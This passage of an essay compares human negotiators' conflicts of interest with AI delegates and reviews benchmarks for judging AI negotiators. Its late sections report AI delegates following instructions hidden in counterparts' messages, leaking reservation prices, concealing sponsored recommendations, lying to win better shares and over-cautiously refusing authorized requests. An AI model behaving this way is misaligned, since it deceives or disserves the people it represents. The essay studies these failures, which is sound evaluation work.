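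Hagmann and Feiler's result also means that the client-work baseline can include losses caused by neither disloyalty nor lack of skill. Two loyal, capable lawyers could fail to settle because each client hired the more stubborn of two candidates. Randomly assigning lawyers, as in Philadelphia's murder cases, would remove this kind of loss, but most paying clients choose their own.

### From students to professionals

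Most people in laboratory experiments are students or online volunteers. They have no license to lose or referrals to gain, and they usually bargain for a few minutes over a few dollars. This could make them either more or less loyal than professionals.

The small stakes in laboratory bargaining may matter less than one might expect. McCabe and Inglis describe ultimatum games in which people made similar offers whether they were dividing $10 or $100. In Indonesia, nearly equal splits remained the most common even when the sum was worth three months of a participant's spending. But these people were bargaining for themselves. A representative who follows instructions when he has nothing to gain by disobeying might steer a client towards the wrong buyer if doing so earned him an extra $10,000.

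Anonymity could make people in experiments more selfish than professionals. McCabe and Inglis report that when people could divide money however they liked, 64 percent kept all of it if they were anonymous, compared with 21 percent if the other person knew who they were. A real estate agent, by contrast, meets her client and may run into him for years afterwards. But as with lawyers, the client's good opinion of her does not prove that she got him a good price.

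The sizes of the losses are also hard to compare, because they are percentages of different amounts. In Haruvy and Roth's experiment, a principal who wanted to keep eight of the ten tokens would lose between 13 and 21 percent of the whole sum if the responder accepted the representative's offer. Levitt and Syverson's same-agent gap in Chicago was 2.9 percent of the whole house price, or about $6,000 on a median house. If the bargaining range on such a house were $30,000, the gap would be 20 percent of it, which is similar to the loss in the experiment. Nobody knows the real range, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but a small percentage of the price can be a large part of the amount in dispute.

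Laboratory and field evidence disagree most clearly about the form of pay. It hardly affected how often negotiations failed in the experiment by Schotter and colleagues, whereas North Carolina's switch to flat fees raised convictions by 11 percent. This may be because a lawyer on a flat fee can save many hours by preparing less, while a laboratory participant who only trades offers has almost no work to avoid. When Gabuthy and colleagues studied lawyers' effort in an experiment, the form of pay did matter.

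## Whether clients know of the conflict and accept it

Home sellers have paid commissions for generations, and most injured people still hire lawyers for a share of the recovery. Some clients may know what these conflicts of interest cost them, accept some disloyalty as normal, and think the service is still worth it. Others may not know about the conflict, or may know about it and dislike it but have no better choice.

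A client's acceptance of her negotiator's conflict of interest is evidence of how much disloyalty she will tolerate only if she has weighed the conflict. The sale price or settlement could be the same whether or not she has.

Researchers have mostly studied what clients know about fees, which is indirect evidence of whether they know about the conflict. A seller can know that she is paying a 6 percent fee without realizing that her agent gains almost nothing by waiting for a better offer. But a client who doesn't understand the fee is unlikely to have thought through the incentives it creates.

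### Fees that hardly vary

Grochulski and Wang (2025), in *Two-sided platforms and the 6 percent real estate broker commission*, examined about 2.58 million Houston listings from 1997 to 2019. In 96.5 percent of them, the seller offered the buyer's agent exactly 3 percent. The rate was nearly as uniform among the cheapest quarter of homes as among the most expensive. At 3 percent, an agent's side would earn $6,000 when a buyer chose a $200,000 house and $24,000 when a buyer chose an $800,000 one, though there is no evidence that helping the second buyer costs more.

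Rates vary more across the country. According to *Real Estate Commissions and Homebuying* (Grochulski and Wang, 2025), the rate was 3 percent in 50.7 percent of American sales in 2019 and 2.5 percent in another 30.7 percent. For homes above $1 million, 2.5 percent was more common than 3 percent. Owners of expensive homes may bargain harder, or more of them may live in places where 2.5 percent is the custom.

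Injury lawyers' fees have been just as steady. Engstrom and Holland Stergar cite studies from the early 1960s to the 2010s that put the usual contingent fee at about one third of the recovery, even though some cases are much riskier and take far more work than others.

A competitive market can also produce a uniform price, but competition should lower that price when the work takes less time. Around 1980, Kentucky courts simplified their procedures and cut the average length of a case from sixteen months to five. Clients who paid by the hour saved about 24 percent, but clients on contingent fees saved nothing because their lawyers took the same percentage for less work.

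Ignorance is only one possible reason for this. Courts in some places limit contingent fees, and lawyers may charge the maximum, as they nearly always do in New York City. Home sellers who offered less than the usual commission risked having buyers' agents avoid their homes, so a well-informed seller might have offered 3 percent too.

### What injury clients compare

Engstrom and Holland Stergar argue that ignorance is the main problem in the market for injury lawyers. In 2024, they and their student researchers checked the websites of 500 law firms, ten from each state, chosen at random from the directory of the main trade association for plaintiffs' lawyers. They spent four minutes on each site looking for the percentage the firm charges, and they counted indirect statements, such as a remark that most local lawyers charge a third.

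Only 22 of the 500 sites, or 4.4 percent, listed a fee percentage. All but one of these listed about one third, and the exception handled workers' compensation claims, for which a judge sets the fee. Only one firm in the sample advertised that it charged less than its competitors. Earlier studies had found fee percentages in less than 2 percent of the websites and Yellow Pages advertisements they examined.

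These figures measure what firms advertise, not what clients know. A client usually learns the percentage when she signs the contract. If nearly every firm charges a third, she loses little by not comparing fees.

Clients also seldom compare the lawyers themselves, which would matter more. All sixty New York injury clients in Rosenthal's study hired the first lawyer who would take their case. A 1991 survey by the research organization RAND found that 69 percent of people who looked for a lawyer after an accident contacted only one, and 5 percent contacted more than three. Both studies are old, and people can now look up lawyers online in minutes. Online ratings may not help much, though, since a former marketing director of one lawyer-rating service got a pet chicken through the service's vetting process.

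Engstrom and Holland Stergar also think that contingent fees are easy to overlook. The client may never owe anything, any payment is months or years away, and the lawyer deducts it from the settlement before giving the client her share. In experiments by Eyal Zamir and Ilana Ritov, people preferred a contingent fee to a flat fee even when they could expect to pay two or three times as much.

But experienced injury lawyers, who know how these fees work, made the same choice. They may have been willing to pay a lot to avoid the risk of losing a case and still owing a fee. This looks more like the first kind of acceptance, at least of the price. The experiments did not test whether clients also accept a lawyer's incentive to settle early.

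### What home buyers and sellers know

Engstrom and Holland Stergar find the same features in the housing market. Clients are inexperienced, rarely negotiate fees and can't easily judge the quality of the work. The commission comes out of the sale proceeds, so nobody pays it directly. A 2019 study found only 4 percent of 263 real estate agents' websites gave any information about commissions. In a 2007 survey, 58 percent of recent buyers and sellers thought the industry, the agents or the government set the rates.

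Buyers had even less reason to think about the fee, since the seller paid both agents. Many believed their agent's help was free, although sellers could recover the cost through a higher price.

The Sling's *Exclusive Listings Are Bad for Homebuyers and Sellers* reports that when a buyer asks to tour a house on Zillow, the site often connects him with a buyer's agent who pays Zillow up to 40 percent of any commission. In a newer survey of more than 850 people by Jerry Wind, a marketing professor, fewer than 1 percent correctly said who would call them after they clicked. Buyers who have never heard of this arrangement can't knowingly accept it, though someone could get the survey question wrong and still suspect that agents pay for leads. The article is also an opinion piece critical of Zillow.

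Sellers seem to rely heavily on their agents' advice. Real Estate News' *Agents a 'powerful' influence on private listing choice* (2026) reports on an April 2026 poll by 1000WATT, a marketing agency for the real estate industry, of 1,000 people who had sold a home through an agent in the previous six months. Sixty percent said their agent had told them they could first market the home privately within the agent's office or company. Private marketing can benefit the firm, which may then earn the commission on both sides.

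Of the sellers who heard about private listings, 43 percent (about a quarter of all sellers in the poll) said the agent had suggested, recommended or "sold" the idea, and half said the agent had presented it as just one possible choice. Among those who chose a private listing, the most common reason was that they trusted their agent's recommendation (22 percent).

This trust would be sensible if the advice were good, but the poll can't show whether it was. Most sellers were content. Just over half thought their agent had marketed the home "very well," and only 7 percent were mostly dissatisfied. But some of the unhappy sellers believed their agents, for their own benefit, had pressed them to accept low offers or limit the home's exposure. These sellers had noticed a possible conflict, though perhaps too late to act on it.

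In the poll, 23 percent of sellers had used a chatbot during the sale. About half of those asked it to assess the agent's suggested price, and 43 percent used it to question the agent's advice. So only about one seller in eight checked the price this way. A chatbot gives sellers a cheap second opinion, but those who check a price don't necessarily suspect disloyalty. They may just doubt that the agent knows the market.

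### Why the commission contract persists

If commissions give agents such poor incentives, sellers and agents could both gain from a better contract. Levitt and Syverson found it puzzling that the usual contract had survived, especially after the internet transformed how travel agents and stockbrokers are paid. They considered three alternatives.

One way to remove the conflict is for the agent to buy the house and resell it, as used-car dealers do with cars. The agent would then keep the whole gain from a higher price. But buying a house ties up a lot of money. Levitt and Syverson put the interest on a $200,000 home at $1,000 to $1,500 a month and suppose that a resale takes three to six months. They conclude that this could well cost more than the conflict of interest.

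By their figures, interest would total $3,000 to $9,000, while a 3.7 percent loss on the same house would be $7,400, so interest alone would exceed the loss only if the resale were slow and borrowing expensive. Their stronger objection is that the house would stand empty in the meantime. That is a waste, whereas a low sale price only moves money from the seller to the buyer.

A seller could also offer a commission rate that rises with the price, such as 1 percent of the price up to $380,000 and 20 percent of anything above that. If the house sells for $400,000, the agent earns $7,800, and she would earn $200 for each further $1,000. This gives her a much stronger reason to hold out than an ordinary commission does.

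But the seller has to know where to set the threshold, and the agent is the person best able to tell her. If the agent persuades her to set it at $360,000, the same sale pays the agent $11,600. The contract would improve the agent's incentives during the sale but create a reason to mislead the seller beforehand.

The seller could instead ask an independent appraiser what the house is worth. An appraiser is fairly cheap and has no stake in the sale price, so they have no reason to favor a quick sale, but they also have less reason to work hard on the estimate. Appraisers may also know less than agents about a particular neighborhood. Levitt and Syverson were still surprised that more sellers don't hire one.

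They also suggest that agents may provide enough other services to be worth their commission despite the conflict, which would be acceptance of the first kind. The 2026 poll gives this some support. Only 32 percent of sellers named negotiating as the agent's most important job, almost as many named advertising the home, and others chose pricing it or handling showings. Someone who hires an agent mainly for advertising and showings might reasonably tolerate a slightly lower price.

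A client who understands conflicts may even have a reason to pay the standard rate. Saul Levmore, a law professor, pointed out in 1993 that an agent has several clients at once, and if they all pay the same percentage on similar homes, she has no financial reason to favor one of them. A seller who negotiates a lower rate might save money, but the agent might then give more time to her other clients.

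### When there is no better choice

Some clients try to negotiate the fee and fail. Jim Xiao told Michigan Public (2025) that agents replied, "nope, that's our rate." Xiao knew about the fee and objected to it.

In Grochulski and Wang's model, nearly all buyers sign exclusive contracts with agents, so an owner who tries to sell without the agents' network finds few buyers. A buyer gains nothing by refusing to sign, because sellers have already agreed to pay the full commission. Everyone acts sensibly, but their combined choices leave the network in control of the market.

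In the model, an owner who needs to move can either sell through the network or keep the house and rent it out. Suppose renting it out, with its taxes, repairs and risk of bad tenants, would cost her 6 percent of the home's value, or $24,000 on a $400,000 house. She will pay any commission up to that amount, so the network charges 6 percent. If the cost of renting out a home is proportional to its value, the rate will be the same for cheap and expensive homes. Better technology for finding buyers won't lower the rate, because it doesn't make renting out the house more attractive.

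The model predicts higher commissions where rents are low compared with house prices, since owners there have less to gain by becoming landlords. Grochulski and Wang found this pattern across 77 local markets in 2019. This supports the model somewhat, but other differences between cities could produce the same pattern. The model also assumes that agents don't compete on price. And owners in Madison, Wisconsin, sold through a local website for about the same prices as agents got, so at least some sellers have had a real alternative.

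### What changed after the 2024 settlement

A lawsuit by Missouri home sellers led to a rough test of whether ignorance kept commissions high. The sellers accused the National Association of Realtors and several large brokerages of conspiring to inflate commissions. At the 2023 trial, some testified that they never knew the rates were negotiable. The jury took less than three hours to award $1.785 billion. The association agreed to a $418 million settlement in March 2024, and an appeals court upheld it in August 2026, as Williams (2026) reported in *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*.

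The new rules took effect in August 2024. Sellers can no longer use the multiple listing service to offer a commission to buyers' agents. Before touring a home with an agent, a buyer has to sign an agreement that states the agent's pay. Agents also have to tell clients that commissions are fully negotiable and not set by law.

If clients' ignorance had been the main reason for high commissions, these rules should have lowered them. The early evidence was mixed. In a RISMedia survey of 1,300 agents, the average total commission fell from 5.64 to 4.96 percent in the months after the settlement. But Jefferson Duarte and David Zhang found in 2025 that rates were roughly unchanged, although some buyers became more likely to do without an agent.

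Later figures show no lasting fall in commissions. The average buyer's agent earned 2.42 percent in the third quarter of 2025, up from 2.36 percent a year earlier, according to Redfin's *The Average Buyer's Agent Commission has Risen Slightly* (2025). On a $400,000 house, the increase is $240. The 2025 rate was about the same as in early 2024, before the new rules. Redfin is a brokerage, and its figures cover only sales by its own agents and its partners, but they come from completed sales rather than agents' answers to a survey.

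The averages combine small changes in opposite directions for cheap and expensive homes. In Redfin's *Real Estate Agent Commissions Haven't Changed Much Since the NAR Settlement* (2025), the rate on homes worth at least $1 million fell from 2.22 to 2.17 percent between the quarter when the rules took effect and early 2025, while the rate on homes under $500,000 rose from 2.42 to 2.49 percent. Buyers and sellers of expensive homes have more to gain from bargaining and may be better at it, though changes this small could have other causes.

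The disclosures may not have been enough to inform buyers. In December 2026, Ostrowski still thought it worth telling them that they could negotiate (*A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money*, 2026). A sentence in a contract is easy to miss, and some agents have found ways around the rules.

Clients may also know more than before but still lack a good alternative. Grochulski and Wang point out that sellers can still pay buyers' agents if they make the offer outside the listing service. Sellers may therefore still fear that agents will avoid their homes if they offer too little. Grochulski and Wang would ban these payments so that buyers had to bargain with their own agents. Many clients may also think the service is worth the money. The figures since 2024 are evidence that ignorance of the rules isn't the whole explanation, but they don't show which of the other explanations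 is right.

### Consent and the law

The new disclosures mainly cover the fee, but disclosing the conflict itself may have more effect. The promotion of in-house sales that Han and Hong studied weakened after disclosure laws, as did the price effects of dual agency in Hawaii. Some clients had apparently gone along with these conflicts only because they did not know about them.

The law of agency forbids hidden conflicts but lets an informed client consent to known ones. It is less clear how much the client has to understand. A home seller who signs a contract for a 6 percent commission knows the rate, but the contract doesn't tell her that her agent might keep only $115 of an extra $7,700 in the sale price. Her consent doesn't allow the agent to lie about an offer. The agent still has a reason to recommend a quick sale, though, and a slight bias in honest-sounding advice is very hard to prove.

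Dual agency is legal in some places if the clients give informed consent, but even then the agent can't be fully loyal to both. Acting lawfully is therefore a lower standard than undivided loyalty.

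## Choosing a baseline for AI delegates

Most tests of AI delegates avoid the problem of human conflicts of interest by leaving out professional negotiators. They score a delegate against the bargaining range, a set of rules or a written contract. A few tests include people, but these are students or ordinary buyers and sellers. No published test appears to compare AI delegates with professionals who negotiate for paying clients.

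### Tests without people

Microsoft names lawyers and real estate agents as models for AI delegates, but its SocialReasoning-Bench includes no results from either profession. In the marketplace half of the test, a delegate has up to ten rounds to buy a product from another AI model. The seller always opens above the buyer's reservation price, so the delegate has to bargain to get an acceptable deal.

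One score, outcome optimality, is the share of the bargaining range that the delegate wins. The other, due diligence, compares each of the delegate's actions with what a "reasonable-agent" policy would do at the same point. Under this policy's fixed rules, an agent gathers the relevant facts, opens with an offer that favors the principal, and concedes only when better options have run out. A delegate that follows the policy at eight of ten steps scores 0.8.

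In the May 2026 results, as marketplace buyers, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash closed nearly every deal but won almost none of the bargaining range. GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both measures in 95 percent of marketplace tasks. The other three mostly followed the policy but still got poor prices in about 90 percent of tasks. Explicit instructions to push for the user's interests raised GPT-5.4's marketplace score by only 0.12. The models did better at scheduling meetings, the other half of the test.

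Microsoft interprets diligent bargaining with a poor result as a lack of ability rather than negligence. That is plausible for models with no stake in the price. But a delegate told by its operator to favor certain sellers could also take all the recommended steps, then concede, and get the same two scores. The policy also reflects only its designers' idea of a good advocate, so a delegate with a better strategy would score lower for using it.

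*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports very different scores on an adapted version of the marketplace test. GPT-4.1, which had won almost nothing in May, won 80 percent of the range, and the newer GPT-5.5 won 98.5 percent. Both versions measure the share of the range in the same way, so the difference probably comes from another part of the setup, such as how hard the seller bargains. A score of 80 percent is therefore hard to interpret without information about the seller. Results from people bargaining with the same seller would show which version was closer to ordinary haggling.

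Hua and colleagues blame weak bargaining partly on companies training AI assistants to be open and agreeable. After they trained a small model on the marketplace task, its share of the range rose from 17 to 84 percent. An agreeable delegate can cost its principal as much as a disloyal one, even if nobody profits from its behavior.

Liu's *Faithful Delegates?* tests legal duties more directly. To pass, a delegate has to reach a deal when an acceptable one exists and walk away when none does. It also has to respect the principal's limit, stay within its authority and keep secrets. Each of the 17 models tested, all free to download, passed between 6 and 75 percent of its negotiations. Across all models, 48 percent of agreements breached at least one duty.

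A common breach was revealing the principal's reservation price, which the models did in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations. Liu measured the effect using a simple rule-based program that won 70 percent of the available gain. When Liu added one sentence stating the reservation price, the program won nothing, because the scripted opponent then offered exactly that amount. Liu designed this opponent to be harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit such a disclosure.

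But a delegate can pass by selling for only a dollar more than its principal's limit, if she permits the sale. Judging fidelity therefore also requires knowing her share of the gain, which Liu reports separately.

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, uses a written contract as the standard. The contract sets out duties such as loyalty, care and obedience, and the test checks whether the delegate's responses honor them. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios. One of its typical failures was excessive caution, such as refusing a request the user had already authorized. Only three of the 47 scenarios tested whether a vendor's payments would influence the delegate. GPT-4o-mini passed all three, but that is too few to show much about conflicts of interest.

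### Tests with people

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with business school students at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, students sold a property to GPT-5. Across 68 sessions, GPT-5 won 60.3 percent of the gains and the students won 39.7 percent. In a job-offer exercise with several issues to trade, students who had just received extra coaching won 53.8 percent, which was not significantly different from GPT-5's share.

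Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students performed about as well as professionals. If the same is true of the students in this study, they provide something like a baseline for people negotiating on their own behalf, since they had no client whose interests they could neglect. But they were bargaining for course credit, feedback and a chance in a lottery rather than for their own houses.

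A home seller choosing a representative wants to know what a professional and an AI delegate would each get from the same buyer, but the property exercise shows only who does better when a student and GPT-5 negotiate against each other. In negotiations between AI models, those that lied more than their opponents won slightly larger shares. A delegate could therefore beat an honest professional partly by using tactics its principal would not want.

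People's results can be a weak standard even without a conflict of interest. In the simulated house sales in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people consistently settled near the middle of the range, at about $230,000. Two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, drifted towards the seller's minimum of $225,000, whether they were buying or selling. People did better than these models as sellers, but settling near the middle doesn't show that they got the best price available.

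*Agentic Interactions* (2026), from the University of Chicago's business school, compared people bargaining directly with people who wrote instructions for AI buyers and sellers. Results varied at least as much when the AI delegates bargained as when people did. They depended heavily on who had written the instructions, and some people were much better than others at getting a delegate to pursue their goals. A delegate's average score therefore partly reflects the skill of the people who instructed it, and a client who writes poor instructions may do much worse than that average.

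In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI delegates traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees and made 186 deals. In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, on an average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one run, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

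People hardly noticed the difference. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. Both models were trying to help, so the gap was in competence. But if people can't detect a gap of more than 10 percent of the price, they are unlikely to notice a delegate that deliberately concedes 3 percent. Client satisfaction is therefore a poor standard for AI delegates, as it is for lawyers and real estate agents.

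A delegate can also fail because it doesn't know what its principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading tastes, and then a delegate traded books for them. The delegates' rankings of ten books agreed with their principals' on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that missing information about people did more harm than poor trading. A human professional who could ask more questions might do better without being more loyal or more skilled at bargaining.

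### How the verdict depends on a disputed premium

Whether an AI delegate passes or fails can depend on estimates of how much more professionals get when they negotiate for themselves than when they negotiate for clients. Suppose a seller will take no less than $380,000 and the buyer will pay up to $420,000. A professional working for the seller gets $400,000, and an AI delegate gets $404,000. Measured from the seller's limit, the professional gained $20,000 and the delegate $24,000, so the delegate scores 120 percent of the client-work baseline.

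Let *q* be the premium that professionals get when they sell for themselves. The delegate's score against the own-account baseline is then

$24,000 / ($400,000 × (1 + *q*) − $380,000)

| Premium on professionals' own sales | Own-account price | AI delegate's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | 120% |
| 1.0% | $404,000 | 100% |
| 1.7% | $406,800 | 90% |
| 2.9% | $411,600 | 76% |
| 3.7% | $414,800 | 69% |

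All four premiums are published estimates of how much more real estate agents get for their own homes than for their clients' homes. The 3.7 percent is Levitt and Syverson's best-known figure for Chicago, and the 1.7 percent is the premium that remained in Phoenix after Liu, Nowak and Smith controlled for the words in listings.

The score moves so much because the $40,000 range is only a tenth of the price, so a premium of 3.7 percent of the price is 37 percent of the range, and a premium of 1.7 percent is 17 percent of it. The same $404,000 can therefore look better than an expert's result or almost a third short of it, depending partly on how a statistician treats phrases such as "new paint" in old listings.

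The width of the range matters too. If the limits were $350,000 and $450,000, a premium of 3.7 percent would put the delegate at 83 percent instead of 69. If they were $390,000 and $410,000, the own-account price of $414,800 would be above this buyer's limit, and the comparison would make no sense. In Chicago, agents waited longer to sell their own homes, so some of their premium may have come from finding another buyer. It would be unfair to expect a delegate that bargains with only one buyer to match a price that agents got by waiting for another buyer.

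### Replacing the client-work baseline

The obvious replacement is the results professionals get when acting for themselves, but these still include their honest mistakes. Financial advisers, for example, often earn commissions on expensive funds, so clients may suspect them of recommending those funds for the money. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared Canadian advisers' personal portfolios with their clients' and found that the advisers made the same mistakes with their own money: they traded often, chased past returns and bought expensive actively managed funds. They continued after leaving the industry, which suggests they weren't doing it just to impress clients.

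By the own-account standard, these advisers were loyal, and an AI delegate that gave the same advice would score 100 percent while its clients lost money. If professionals get the same results for themselves as for their clients, that is evidence of loyalty but not of skill. Even the evidence of loyalty may be weak, because someone who sells expensive funds for a living has a reason to come to believe in them. An honest mistake could then be a lasting effect of the conflict of interest.

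Studying experts' work for relatives would extend the comparison to professions where few people act for themselves. An injury lawyer, for example, may have a brother with a claim. Lopez found that real estate agents' relatives got about the same premium on their home sales as the agents got on their own. But a lawyer might work harder for her brother than she would for a stranger at any fee, or do less because she was handling the case as a favor. Such cases are also rare, and court files are unlikely to identify them.

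Salaried and flat-fee experts gain nothing when a client holds out for more money, but their results vary. Philadelphia's public defenders got much better results than other professionals, while North Carolina's lawyers got worse results after the switch to flat fees. A baseline from either group would avoid the bias of a commission, but it would reflect workload, resources and a weaker incentive to work hard.

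A more promising remedy is to pay professionals for their results in the test. The designer could hire real estate agents, give them the same simulated sale and buyer as the AI delegates, and pay them $10 for every $1,000 they got above the seller's limit. If the limit were $380,000, an agent who sold for $404,000 would earn $240. She would have no other clients or advertising costs, so her interests and the seller's would nearly coincide.

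The designer could also measure the conflict's effect directly by randomly assigning half the agents to work for something like an ordinary commission, with a cost for each extra round of bargaining. Suppose the share of the range that agents won had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, and the conflict lowered the average share by 17 points, as a 1.7 percent premium would in the example above. Then about 22 agents in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

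The stakes would still be tiny compared with selling one's own house, and an agent who has spent twenty years closing deals quickly might keep doing so whatever the test paid. A short simulation also leaves out skills such as finding buyers and judging when to wait. If the agents believe they are bargaining for themselves, some may hold back for fear of seeming greedy, as women did in the salary experiment. It would be better for the designer to tell them that they represent someone else and still pay them by result.

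### Replacing people with a calculation

Using a computed best result as the baseline would avoid the dispute over real estate agents. In the $380,000 to $420,000 example, the AI delegate would score 60 percent, but that might be excellent for a representative that doesn't know the buyer's limit.

Game theory offers a fairer baseline. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) calculates what perfectly rational bargainers would do if each side knew only its own private information. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, AI bargainers reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible joint gain. But they took about three rounds on average, while rational bargainers would take 1.25. After a deduction for delay, the AI bargainers kept 66.2 percent of the gain, compared with 96.4 percent for the rational ones.

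The deduction matters because the highest price isn't always the best result, just as the alter ego lawyer would stop work when another hour cost the client more than it added. But these percentages measure how much the two bargainers wasted together, not how well either one served its principal. The calculation also assumes a rational opponent, and the best strategy against a real car dealer or a stubborn neighbor may be different.

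Neither kind of calculation separates competence from fidelity. A tester can separate them in an AI delegate by running it through the same negotiation with and without a suspected conflict, a comparison that is impossible with people. Suppose a delegate sells the house for $412,000 on average under neutral instructions, but for $404,000 when its operator will earn a fee from the buyer's bank. The tester can conclude, without any human baseline, that the conflict cost the seller $8,000 on average.

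Microsoft's two sets of instructions work in a similar way. GPT-5.4 won 12 percent more of the marketplace range when told to push for the user, so under basic instructions it fell at least that far short of what it could do. This is a shortfall in fidelity by the ordinary definition, but a conflict of interest did not cause it.

If a developer has trained a model to favor certain sellers, this method won't detect the preference, because it will affect both runs. A tester would have to vary the seller's identity instead, for example by having the delegate buy the same product with the same limits from the developer's partner and from a competitor.

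### Conflicts that come from the developer

An ordinary commission limits how far a real estate agent's interests can depart from her client's. She may want a quick sale, but she would never prefer a low price for its own sake, because it would also reduce her commission. She also has a license and a reputation to protect.

AI delegates don't earn commissions or want to leave early for a holiday, so they could be more loyal than any human. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market of AI buyers and sellers, principals lose money only through their delegates' mistakes, not through misaligned incentives. But in *Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Smith, Wu and King warn that the company that trains a delegate or offers it to the public may steer it towards the company's own interests. There is currently no requirement or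 standard way to disclose such conflicts.

The brief's main example is Amazon, whose shopping assistant can buy products for users, including from other companies' websites. Amazon has a financial incentive to keep shoppers in its app and to favor its advertisers, and it doesn't tell users how the assistant weighs its own products against others. The brief does not show that Amazon has acted on this incentive.

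Some experimental evidence suggests that models will comply with such steering. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes a study by Wu and others in which 23 language models gave shopping recommendations. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Some of this behavior followed from the operator's instructions, which the user wouldn't normally see.

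This kind of conflict can have the opposite effect from a commission. A company that takes a percentage from sellers earns more when the delegate it provides to a buyer pays a higher price. The conflict can also affect every user at once. If an instruction made a delegate overpay by 1 percent on a million purchases of $400 each, users would lose $4 million in total but only $4 per purchase. Smith and colleagues point out that such breaches would be hard to see and would usually cost each person too little to justify a lawsuit.

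Outsiders can steer a delegate as well. In Liu's test, the other side sometimes hid an instruction in its message, such as to accept the offer. Models followed the instruction in 5 to 57 percent of these cases. A home buyer can try to charm or bribe a seller's agent, but he can't control her by hiding an instruction in his offer.

Cheong and colleagues argue that the usual restraints on human representatives don't work for AI delegates. Liability can't deter a model, which has no assets or reputation to lose. Several companies may have shaped its behavior, which makes it hard to assign blame. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none included duties of loyalty.

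The companies themselves do have assets and reputations, and a company caught selling its users' interests could lose many customers. A company could also promise loyalty to attract customers. Greenwood notes that firms selling software to lawyers often accept limited duties of this kind because their customers need confidentiality. But a company's reputation suffers only if someone discovers the disloyalty, and the people in Project Deal couldn't tell when they had the weaker delegate.

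How much disloyalty clients accept from humans therefore doesn't show how much they should accept from an AI delegate. Clients may reasonably tolerate a human's divided interests because removing them is expensive, but a company that has told its delegate to favor a partner can remove the instruction and lose almost nothing except the income it brought in. Smith and colleagues would make loyalty a legal duty of developers and operators, starting in fields such as finance and health care, and would require them to disclose referral fees. They doubt that disclosure alone would be enough, since users rarely see the options a delegate rejected.

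### Why the human baseline is still useful

The client-work baseline is still the right one for a homeowner choosing between a real estate agent and an AI delegate, but she also has to count fees, which can matter more than bargaining. Suppose the agent in the earlier example charges 3 percent of the $400,000 price, and the AI service costs $500. The homeowner keeps $388,000 with the agent and $403,500 with the AI delegate. Only $4,000 of that $15,500 difference comes from the delegate's higher sale price of $404,000. If the delegate had sold the house for $395,000, which is 75 percent of the client-work baseline, she would still have kept $6,500 more than with the agent. However, she would have to show the house and handle the paperwork herself, and avoiding that work could easily be worth more than $6,500 to some sellers.

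Human results also show how hard a test is. The AI buyers in Microsoft's marketplace won almost nothing, but without results from people in the same role, we can't tell whether the buyers bargained badly or faced an exceptionally tough seller. If experienced negotiators had won half the bargaining range from the same seller, the models' failure would be clear, but if they had also won almost nothing, the seller's script would need fixing. The negotiators' conflicts of interest matter little here, since an error of a few percentage points would not hide such a large difference.
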